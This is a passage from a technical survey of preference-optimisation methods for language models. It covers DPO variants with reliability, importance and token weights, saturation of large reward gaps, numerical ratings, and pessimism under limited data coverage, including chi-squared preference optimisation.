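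$$\log\frac{\sigma(1.5)}{\sigma(-3)} = 2.85,$$

not at the intended 1.5. Rho's first proposition states that the minimum is $\gamma h$ for every pair, which holds only where the cut-off does not apply.

When each pair has one label, the loss approaches its minimum only as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses goes to infinity, whatever the weight. The weight therefore affects only how fast the gap grows. When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight always lies between ½ and 2, which shifts the gap late in training by at most 0.69.

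Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Reddit summaries and reported net win rates, meaning wins minus losses, on 1,000 posts. The method's net win rate was 31% to 35% against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and 2% to 11% against β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. An ablation tested the two halves of the method separately, using the starting model as the opponent. Plain DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45%, damping clear preferences alone raised this to between 48% and 52%, and amplifying close ones alone raised it to between 80% and 83%.

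Nearly all of the benefit thus came from the half that exaggerates small preferences. This counts somewhat against the view that training works best when each pair's gap equals its log-odds, although the experiment covers only one task and did not measure the gaps. Weak pairs may also have been undertrained when DPO stopped, in which case amplification would have moved their gaps towards their targets rather than past them.

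### Reliability weights

Weights for reliability depend on the label almost by definition, because a label looks suspicious when it contradicts the others. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, give each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it reports the true preference and not its opposite. If $m$ is the gap in favour of the labelled winner, the loss is

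$$-\log\big[w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

A weight of 1 gives DPO, a weight of ½ removes the label's influence, and a weight below ½ reverses the push.

The reliability loss resembles cDPO, except that cDPO averages the two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. With $c = 0.8$, cDPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, whereas the reliability loss with $w = 0.8$ keeps falling as the gap grows. Even if one label in five is a mistake, a label for A is most probable when A is certainly better, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows.

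Training alternates between fitting the policy and estimating the weights. The method divides each gap by a robust measure of the spread of gaps in the dataset, giving a standardised gap $z$. A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts it clearly, with $z$ below $-b$ for a chosen cut $b$. Below the cut, the weight on the first pass is

$$w = \frac{\lambda\,(1+d)}{2d\,(1+\lambda)}, \qquad d = \tanh\frac{|z|}{2}, \qquad \lambda = e^{b}-1.$$

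On later passes, lowering a label's weight further carries a smaller penalty if the weight is already low, so some weights can fall to zero, and those labels count as reversed.

The method cannot tell a mistake from a minority opinion. Suppose that 80% of annotators sincerely prefer A, the fitted gap is 1.39, and the spread is 1. With the cut of 0.85 that Luo and colleagues used for language models, each label for B gets a weight of 0.76. Refitting the policy with weight $w$ on those labels puts the predicted share for A at

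$$\sigma(m) = \frac{0.8\,w}{2w-1}.$$

At $w = 1$, which is plain DPO, the right-hand side is 0.8, and the ten labels give a gap of 1.39. At $w = 0.9$ it is 0.9, and the gap rises to 2.20. Below $w = 0.83$ it exceeds 1, so no finite gap minimises the loss.

Luo and colleagues standardise the gaps because down-weighting makes them larger at each refit. Their theorems for a linear model guarantee the direction of the preference but not its scale. They also prove that no method can decide from one label whether it was flipped with an error rate below $1/(1+e^{|m^*|})$, where $m^*$ is the true gap, even when the true rewards are known and flips are as common as correct labels. For the 8-of-10 pair, this minimum is 20%. Identifying every flip among $n$ labels requires gaps of around $\log n$, or 9.9 for 20,000 labels.

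The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 19,852 comparisons with some of the labels reversed at random. The table shows win rates against a DPO model trained on the unreversed labels. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that mixes each label with its reverse.

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
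| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The win rate held up even with 30% of the labels reversed, but probably not because the method identified the reversed labels. It flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well while spreading its correction evenly over reversed and correct labels. Some other effect of softening the labels may account for much of the benefit in both cases. cDPO was given the true share of reversed labels and still did worse than DPO, so not every form of softening helps.

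### Importance weights

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* weights pairs by relevance. Preference data usually come from an earlier policy, and the penalty for drift implicit in DPO approximates the KL penalty well only near that policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* corrects for this by weighting each pair by how much likelier the current policy is than the reference policy to produce both of its responses:

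$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} = e^{u+v},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two log-ratios. If the reference policy generated the data and gives some probability to every response the current policy can write, the weighted loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The products can be enormous for long responses, so the method caps them. (The printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, but a cap requires the minimum.) Training has to hold the weight constant in each gradient step. Otherwise the policy could reduce the loss simply by making both responses improbable.

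Swapping the winner and the loser leaves $u+v$ unchanged, so this weight does not depend on the label. When labels for a pair disagree, the loss is therefore still minimised at the log-odds.

The weight can almost halt training on a pair with one label. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the preferred response lost 0.2 nats for every 1.05 that the rejected one lost. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight falls as $e^{-14.7m}$ and is down to 1% at a reward gap of 0.31. The gap still grows without limit, but reaching the target of 1.39 would take hundreds of millions of time units. This slowdown comes from the fall in the two responses' combined log-probability, whatever the pair's target. If the preferred response instead gains exactly what the rejected one loses, the weight stays at 1 and the pair trains as it would under DPO.

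As mentioned earlier, runs settled at about 30 nats of KL divergence, because the average importance ratio fell during training and fewer and fewer pairs contributed updates. In summarisation experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. At $\beta = 0.01$, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the importance-weighted runs kept improving or stayed flat. On a dialogue dataset, importance weighting achieved a win rate of 74.0%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

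### Token weights

A rejected response often contains correct steps and useful phrasing as well as the error that cost it the comparison. DPO lowers the probability of all of it. *GAW-PO*, from October 2026, gives each token of the rejected response its own weight, replacing the log-ratio $v$ with

$$\sum_t w_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})}, \qquad w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

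The score $s_t$ is the larger of two inner products. The first is between the gradient of the token's log-probability and a gradient that represents the preferred response. The second replaces the latter with the average gradient over all preferred responses in the dataset. A high score means that penalising the token would also lower the probability of good responses, which is the mechanism behind likelihood displacement. In one rejected answer about chemical oxides, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

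The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.49, so even the worst token receives only about three quarters of DPO's penalty. If every rejected token had a weight of 0.49, raising both log-ratios by 1 nat would widen the weighted reward gap by $0.51\beta$, whichever response won. Conflicting labels therefore no longer stop the two rewards from rising, and the loss keeps pushing up the probabilities of both responses until they can go no higher. The paper acknowledges that its objective is a surrogate that no longer corresponds exactly to the RLHF problem, so its implicit rewards are not Bradley-Terry estimates.

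Token weights averaged 42.0 on 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.0, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, 209,000 preference pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. The learning rate for the token weights was five times DPO's, which could explain the 1-point difference.

Token weighting had a much larger effect in the sweep mentioned earlier, where DPO collapsed at low $\beta$ and both methods used the same learning rate. The two methods performed similarly at high $\beta$, but the score with token weights kept rising as $\beta$ fell and reached 47.8 at $\beta = 0.002$, higher than any DPO score in the sweep.

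Two control runs at $\beta = 0.002$ tested how much of this protection depends on choosing the right tokens. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 scored 45.7, and random weights scored 44.5. Most of the protection therefore came from roughly halving the penalty on rejected responses, which takes one line of code. Choosing the tokens added another 2.1 points, mostly on programming problems, but required 63 GPU-hours of preparation for a training run that takes 40.

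## What goes wrong when the reward gap is large

Most of the examples so far used a pair on which 80% of annotators agree. Near-unanimous preferences are harder to handle because the logistic curve saturates, meaning that the preference probability barely changes once the reward gap is large. The probability is 0.73 at a gap of 1, 0.993 at a gap of 5 and 0.9997 at a gap of 8.

Suppose the true reward gap between responses A and B is 8, so annotators choose B about once in 3,000 comparisons. If a developer collects 1,000 comparisons, there is a 72% chance that all of them favour A, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. If one comparison favours B, the estimate is $\log 999$, or 6.9, and if two do, it is 6.2. A thousand comparisons therefore cannot produce an estimate close to 8. A unanimous result for A is still evidence of a strong preference, since it puts the gap above 5.8 with 95%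 confidence, but it sets no upper limit.

Statisticians have long known about these infinite estimates. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) traces a condition equivalent to the chain of wins described earlier back to 1957. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out that when this condition fails, some estimated probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1.

### The information in a comparison

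A short derivation shows how quickly comparisons lose their value as the gap grows. Let $d$ be the gap and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one comparison is

$$y\log\sigma(d) + (1-y)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Its first derivative is $y - \sigma(d)$ and its second is $-\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish one value of $d$ from its neighbours, is the second derivative with its sign reversed:

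$$I(d) = p(1-p), \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $p = \sigma(d)$ and $n$ is the number of comparisons. At large gaps $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-d}$, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the comparisons needed for a given precision by about 2.7.

| True gap | Preference probability | Information | Standard error, 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 |
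|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 350 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.39 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 6,500 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | Usually no finite estimate | 48,000 |

Careless annotators make the problem worse. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators whose choices respond to only part of the reward difference. If their choices respond half as strongly, the most information one label can carry falls to a quarter. Outright mistakes also limit how large a gap the labels can reveal. If annotators record the wrong choice 1% of the time, the log-odds of the recorded labels are 4.4 at a true gap of 6 and 4.6 at a true gap of 8, and they stay at about 4.6 however large the gap becomes.

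Sun and colleagues derive the same factor by a different argument. They prove that a reward model's error in the reward gap is roughly its error in the preference probability divided by $p(1-p)$. An error of 0.001 in the probability changes a gap of 0.2 by 0.004, but it can turn a gap of 6 into 5.7 or 6.5. They therefore recommend comparing responses with similar rewards.

Errors in the size of a reward gap change the KL-penalised optimum even when the reward model puts responses in the right order, because the optimum weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected by these errors as long as the order is right, since it keeps the top-scoring response whatever the scores are.

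Pairs with large reward gaps can still be useful for training. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains that in a linear reward model, the information from a pair is $p(1-p)$ multiplied by the outer product of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Very different responses therefore reveal more about the model's weights, unless the outcome is almost certain. The paper compares that case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. With a single feature, the information from a pair with gap $d$ is proportional to $d^2p(1-p)$, which peaks at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of annotators agree. A gap of 6 still provides a fifth of the peak information, while a gap of 0.2 provides only a fiftieth. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) similarly finds that a reward with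 large margins is easier to learn. Strong preferences help a model learn which features people value, but they are a poor way to measure how far apart two particular responses are.

### Measuring a large gap in steps

Developers can measure a large gap more precisely by comparing A and B with responses of intermediate quality. Suppose two such responses divide a gap of 6 into three steps of 2, and the developer splits 1,000 comparisons evenly among the steps. Each step has a standard error of 0.17, and their sum has a standard error of 0.29, less than half the 0.64 from comparing A with B directly 1,000 times. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) extends this reasoning to whole sets of items. Its error bound is based on the Fisher information, which depends on which items annotators compared and how closely matched they were.

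Inferring the preference between two responses from their comparisons with a third works only when those preferences are moderate. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two models that both give response K a 2% chance of beating J. One model gives I a 99.99% chance of beating K, and the other gives it 98.01%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model implies that I beats J 99.5% of the time, and the second implies an even split. A difference of less than 2 percentage points in the preference for I over K therefore changes the implied preference for I over J by about 49 points.

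An algorithm that chooses its own comparisons can avoid most of the loss caused by saturation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, with rewards between $-B$ and $B$. Standard analyses include a factor of about $e^{2B}$, or about 400 for gaps up to 6. In each round, their algorithm takes the response with the highest estimated reward and compares it with another promising response whose reward gap to the first is still uncertain. They prove that the exponential factor then affects only a part of the total loss that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Standard DPO cannot choose its comparisons because it trains on a fixed dataset.

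### A weak pair and a strong pair

Two pairs illustrate the effect on the regularisers. The weak pair has a true reward gap of 0.2, and 55% of annotators prefer A. The strong pair has a true reward gap of 6, and 99.75% prefer A. The table shows where each loss has its minimum, first with one label for A on each pair, then with the exact preference shares, supplied as soft labels or by a very large number of annotators.

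| Loss | Weak pair, one label | Strong pair, one label | Weak pair, exact share | Strong pair, exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target gap | 0.20 | 6.00 | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| DPO | Infinite | Infinite | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| cDPO, a soft label for each pair | Infinite | Infinite | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| cDPO, constant soft label of 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.16 | 2.18 |
| Geometric averaging | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
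| IPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cal-DPO at beta 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

These values come from the formulas for isolated pairs, not from training runs. With one label each, the two pairs get the same gap under any loss function because their data are identical. To tell them apart, a method needs other information, such as similar pairs, a reward model or numerical ratings.

Early stopping keeps DPO's gaps finite but gives both pairs the same gap. In the time units of the earlier one-pair calculation, DPO passes the weak pair's target at time 0.4 and the strong pair's at time 408. At time 29, both gaps are 3.3, which is far above the weak pair's target but only about half the strong pair's. Early-stopped DPO therefore tends to exaggerate slight preferences but not strong ones.

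### Soft labels close to 1

Soft labels protect the weak pair well, but they offer less protection as the label approaches 1. The target in cDPO is the log-odds of the soft label, which is 4.6 at 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and 9.2 at 0.9999. If the model supplying the soft labels rates the strong pair at 0.9999 instead of 0.9975, this error of about a quarter of a percentage point raises the target from 6 to 9.2. An error of the same size on the weak pair would move the target by 0.01.

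The inflated target does less damage than you would expect from these figures, because cDPO approaches it slowly. Once the gap has passed 6, the loss gradient pushing it towards 9.2 has a magnitude of at most 0.0024, compared with 0.5 at the start of training.

Geometric averaging multiplies the reward gap inside the loss by $2c-1$, where $c$ is the soft label. At $c = 0.9975$ the factor is 0.995, so the loss is almost exactly DPO. Such high labels are common. In the standard datasets that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* examined, many soft labels are above 0.95.

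On the weak pair the factor is only 0.1, so the push starts small but fades very slowly. At time 29 the weak pair's gap is 1.4, less than half of DPO's. By time 408, when the strong pair has reached its target of 6, the weak pair's gap is 13. A developer who trains until the strong preferences fit would end up with a policy that treats a 55% majority as nearly certain. The published experiments stopped far too early, or shared parameters too much, to show whether this happens in a real model.

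### Caps that undershoot strong preferences

IPO, Cal-DPO with its default rewards and cDPO with a constant soft label all cap the reward gap, so they keep the gap for strong preferences below its target. Label smoothing of 0.1, which is cDPO with $c = 0.9$, caps the gap at $\log 9$, or 2.2. To allow a gap of 6, a developer would have to reduce the smoothing to 0.0025, but then the gap for a weak pair with only one label could also grow to 6.

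As the earlier IPO example showed, a capped reward gap may be too small to correct a reference policy that strongly favours the wrong response. Suppose the reference policy favours an unsafe answer over a refusal by 30 nats, and annotators prefer the refusal with a true reward gap of 6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the full gap shifts the log-odds by 60 nats towards the refusal, so the trained policy favours the refusal by 30. With label smoothing of 0.1, the shift is only 22 nats, and the unsafe answer remains about 3,000 times as likely as the refusal. Cal-DPO shifts the log-odds by 10 nats and IPO by 5.

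Lowering $\beta$ increases these shifts for every pair. IPO would need a $\beta$ of about 0.008 to move the strong pair by 60 nats. A weak pair with one label would then also move by 60 nats, although its true gap justifies a shift of only 2 nats at $\beta = 0.1$.

If the reference policy has no such bias, undershoot may be harmless. A shift of 22 nats already makes the rejected response billions of times less likely than the preferred one, and users would not notice a further 38 nats.

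The experimental evidence for harm from undershoot is mixed. In Rho's experiments, Margin Adaptive DPO had a net win rate of 65% to 68% against IPO, about twice its rate against DPO. Rho attributes IPO's weakness to its uniform target. However, damping clear preferences slightly improved DPO, which would be surprising if undershoot were the main problem.

The results in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* don't fit the undershoot explanation well either. Against responses from PaLM 2-L, IPO did better than DPO on helpful dialogue, winning 91% of comparisons, but much worse on everyday plans, winning 56%. The plans had more moderate preferences than the dialogue, so a cap on strong preferences should have mattered less there. Neither study compared the trained gaps with their targets.

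### Which pairs control the gradient

A loss can have its minimum in the right place and still pull a pair towards it too weakly or too strongly. For a logistic loss with an accurate soft label, the slope near the minimum is approximately

$$p(1-p)\,(m - \text{target}),$$

where $m$ is the current gap. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the Fisher information again. For a squared loss, such as reward model distillation, the slope is simply proportional to the error. The table shows the strength of the pull when a gap is 3 units away from its target, taking half the squared error as the squared loss.

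| Position of the gap | Logistic, weak pair | Logistic, strong pair | Squared, either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below target | 0.49 | 0.045 | 3 |
| 3 above target | 0.41 | 0.002 | 3 |

Logistic losses have almost no gradient on the strong pair once the policy ranks it correctly. This is reasonable, because the labels contain so little information about the size of the reward gap. But if something else, such as an update for a similar pair, pushes the gap too high, the loss does little to correct it.

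Squared losses have the opposite weakness, because they weight all targets equally even though the largest targets tend to be the least accurate. Suppose a batch has 60 weak pairs whose targets are off by 0.1 and 4 strong pairs whose targets are off by 2. If the policy matches the true gaps, the strong pairs account for 96% of the total squared error. Weighting each squared error by $p(1-p)$ would remove most of this imbalance, and near the minimum it would turn the squared loss into the logistic one.

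Experiments have not isolated the effect of errors in large targets. Sun, Zhang and colleagues got worse results with the squared distance, but their targets were exact, so such errors cannot explain the difference.

An example published in October 2026 shows that logistic losses also disregard the size of the true reward difference at the start. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, consider two pairs of solutions to a planning problem, with a coefficient of 0.05 in the role of $\beta$:

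| | Reward difference | Log-probability difference (nats) | Predicted preference | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second pair | 0.01 | −50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The second pair gets almost twice as much push as the first, although its reward difference is a thousand times smaller, because the push depends only on the predicted preference. The first pair's push is still substantial here, but it would fall to 0.05 once the pair's gap reached 3, however much better the preferred solution was.

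Their remedy gives pairs with larger reward differences a larger weight and adds an equal, constant weight in both directions. They prove that the minimum for a pair is then at

$$m = \log\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{\Delta r}{\overline{\Delta r}}\right),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the pair's reward difference, $\overline{\Delta r}$ is the average absolute difference in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weighting. This target is finite and rises with the reward difference, but only logarithmically. In a batch containing just the weak and the strong pair, with $\lambda = 1$, the gaps settle at 0.06 and 1.08. The order is right, but both are well below their log-odds.

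The method did well on planning problems, mainly those larger than the ones it had trained on. In the orienteering problem, a route has to collect as much value as possible within a travel budget. With 100 stops, the weighted and unweighted losses scored almost the same, at 33.29 and 33.26. With 500 stops and no further training, the weighted loss scored 74.9 and the unweighted loss 35.7. On one of the other problems with 500 stops, the unweighted loss did marginally better. A computer can calculate the exact value of every route, so these experiments, which did not involve language models, had reliable reward differences that preference labels do not supply.

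### Clipping and a bounded reward range

Clipping a target means replacing any value above a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 4, the strong pair's target becomes 4 and the weak pair's stays at 0.2. This introduces an error of 2 on the strong pair, but it prevents an estimate of 9 or infinity from doing any harm. A natural limit could be $\log(n-1)$, the largest finite estimate that $n$ comparisons can produce, which is 2.2 for ten comparisons and 6.9 for a thousand.

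Limiting the policy's gap works less well than limiting the target. With one label per pair, DPO pushes both gaps up to the limit of 4, including the weak pair's. A bounded reward range has the same drawback, because it keeps the gap finite but doesn't determine where below the bound the gap should settle.

Limits on the gradient also help keep training stable. Rho tested the cut-off in Margin Adaptive DPO by reversing the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with large estimated gaps, and turning off ordinary gradient clipping. Training remained stable with the cut-off, but without it the size of the gradient spiked by orders of magnitude.

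The drawback is the loss of the damping described earlier. With that example's settings, the strong pair settles close to 6 instead of the intended 3. This follows from the formula, and Rho's experiments did not test it.

### Adding numerical ratings

A numerical rating can record how much better one response is, which a single preference label cannot. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, published in February, add the difference between two responses' ratings to the DPO data. Let $\hat g$ be this rating gap, in favour of the labelled winner. Their two main losses are

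$$\text{RDPO:}\quad -\log\sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat g\right), \qquad \text{ML-RDPO:}\quad -\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(m-\hat g)^2}{2V}.$$

A small $\beta_1$ or a small $V$ expresses more trust in the ratings.

RDPO has the same form as DPO with an offset, so with one label its loss is still minimised at an infinite gap. Unlike the offsets described earlier, $\hat g$ changes sign when a label contradicts the ratings. With many labels the gap therefore settles at the log-odds plus $(\beta/\beta_1)\hat g$. If the ratings are accurate and $\beta_1 = \beta$, this is twice the log-odds, or 0.4 and 12 for the two pairs. The doubling is intentional. The method adds the rating to the reward, which here has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient.

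ML-RDPO adds reward model distillation to DPO, and it passes the two-pair test when the ratings are accurate and on the log-odds scale. With $V = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, a single label can move the reward gap at most 0.01 away from the rating gap. The weak pair's reward gap settles at 0.20 and the strong pair's at 6.00. If a rating gap is wrong, a single label can still correct it by at most 0.01.

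Ratings have the greatest advantage over comparisons when the gap is large, because their precision need not fall as the gap grows. If a rating gap has normally distributed errors with variance $V$, its Fisher information is $1/V$ at any true gap. With a variance of 1, one rating gap gives as much information as about 4 comparisons on the weak pair and about 400 on the strong pair. Real rating scales have end points, though, so ratings can also saturate.

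Viano and colleagues prove a matching result for whole policies. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, their bound on ML-RDPO's shortfall from the optimal policy is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min\{e^{R}R^2,\; R^2+V\}}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The first term in the minimum reflects preference labels alone and the second reflects the ratings. At $R = 6$ and $V = 1$, the second is about 390 times smaller, so the same guarantee requires about 390 times fewer pairs. The proof assumes unbiased, normally distributed rating errors, data that cover the policy's responses, and a policy whose implicit gaps stay between $-R$ and $R$. It compares upper bounds, so it does not establish that DPO actually needs that many more pairs. Viano and colleagues also cite a conjecture that no method can avoid the exponential factor when it has only a fixed set of preference labels.

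The theorem for RDPO guarantees a result about as good as the better of the two sources, labels or ratings, would give, but only if $\beta_1$ matches their relative accuracy, which a developer would have to estimate. The theorem also requires $m - (\beta/\beta_1)\hat g$ to stay within a bounded range. A penalty that encourages this bound improved results on Llama and Mistral models, which is some practical support for it.

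In the main experiments, Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared their responses with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and ML-RDPO in two. The researchers tuned the trust settings of both new methods on one of the three models but used standard settings for most baselines. IPO and distillation, which use squared losses, needed a learning rate ten times lower, as one would expect if large errors dominate their gradients. The experiments did not separate strong preferences from weak ones, so they show that ratings help overall but not whether they do so by overcoming saturation.

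Inaccurate ratings reduced RDPO's benefit when it gave them too much weight. Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the two responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs. RDPO's performance fell quickly with $\beta_1 = 1/40$, which gives the ratings four times the weight of the learned reward, but hardly changed with $\beta_1 = 1/10$, which weights the two equally.

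## Caution about responses the data do not cover

A policy can match the target reward gap on every training pair and still go wrong on responses that no pair contains. The preference labels provide no check on the rewards learned for these responses, and optimisation favours those whose rewards are too high. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited data coverage among the fundamental difficulties of learning from a fixed dataset.

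The usual approach in reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means scoring a response that the data barely cover at the low end of the range consistent with the data.

### A rare, lucky response

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example with one prompt and four responses. With 1,000 labelled pairs, it looks like this:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
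|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and lucky | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |

The reference policy generated both responses in every pair, and there is about a 14% chance that no pair contains either rare response. The example allows only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. If neither rare response appears in the data, both functions fit equally well, and training may pick the wrong one by chance. The learned reward gap between the adequate and poor responses would still be correct, but a worthless rare response would have the highest learned reward.

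The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$ this factor is about 22,000 for the adequate response and 485 million for the lucky one. The lucky response is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, but its factor is about 22,000 times larger, so the optimised policy produces it 96% of the time. The optimised policy's average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. The adequate response drops from 50% to 4%, so the example also shows likelihood displacement.

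The penalty fails because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Always giving the lucky response produces a divergence of $\log 2{,}000$, or 7.6 nats, which at $\beta = 0.05$ is a penalty of 0.38. The penalty for always giving the adequate response is 0.03. The difference of 0.35 is less than the 0.5 that the policy gains in learned reward.

A larger $\beta$ would help here. At 0.14, the average true reward is 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a policy that always gives the adequate response. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the best response is only slightly better than the others. A $\beta$ large enough to control the lucky response is too large for the policy to learn this slight preference. They prove that with $n$ pairs, whatever the value of $\beta$, there is a fixed chance that the policy falls short by at least a constant multiple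 of $1/\log n$. Their own method has a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$. Going from a thousand pairs to a million halves $1/\log n$ but divides $1/\sqrt n$ by about 32.

### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Coverage describes how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy would produce. If the reference policy generated the data, a common measure is the coverage coefficient, also called the concentrability coefficient:

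$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for the policy that always gives the adequate response, and 2,000 for a policy that always gives one of the rare ones.

The coefficient limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e$ be the error in a response's learned reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

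$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\;\varepsilon.$$

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.03, so the learned reward looks accurate on fresh samples from the reference policy. For the policy that always gives the adequate response, the average error is at most 0.04. For the policy that always gives the lucky response, the bound is 1.4 and the actual error is 1.

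Guarantees for methods without pessimism, such as DPO, depend on all-policy concentrability, which is the largest coefficient among all the policies that the model could represent. A single-policy guarantee depends only on the coefficient of a chosen comparison policy, so the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This includes the reference policy, so training cannot make the model much worse. The number of pairs needed is proportional to the coefficient, so competing with the adequate response takes a thousandth of the data needed to compete with a rare one.

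No method could tell from these labels which rare response is excellent. Pessimism gives up on both and settles for the adequate one.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need coverage of every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. However, Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of linear policies in which PPO also needs full coverage. Generating new responses is not enough by itself. In the four-response example, reinforcement learning against the same learned reward would approach the same bad optimum unless someone labelled the new responses.

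### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that grows as fast as the coverage coefficient. Let $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,(C^\pi - 1).$$

Their objective subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of this divergence and the KL divergence. For one prompt, it is

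$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[z\,r - \beta\big(\tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z\big)\Big].$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to $z$ has the same value, $\lambda(x)$, for every response. This gives a new link between policy and reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \lambda(x).$$

The constant that depends on the prompt again cancels within a pair, so chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) is DPO with the link $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$. The KL term is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the link would then fail. χPO also clips the reward gap to the range $[-2R, 2R]$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward.

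The new link changes the policy that a given reward produces, but not the target gap. If labels disagree, the minimum is still at their log-odds (if that is within the clipping range), and a single label still pushes the gap up to the limit. Up to constant factors, the largest possible ratio $z$ is $1 + R/\beta$ under χPO and $e^{R/\beta}$ under DPO. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these are 21 and 485 million.

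The next table gives the exact optimum for the wrong reward in the four-response example.

| Beta | KL: lucky response | KL: true reward | χPO: lucky response | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
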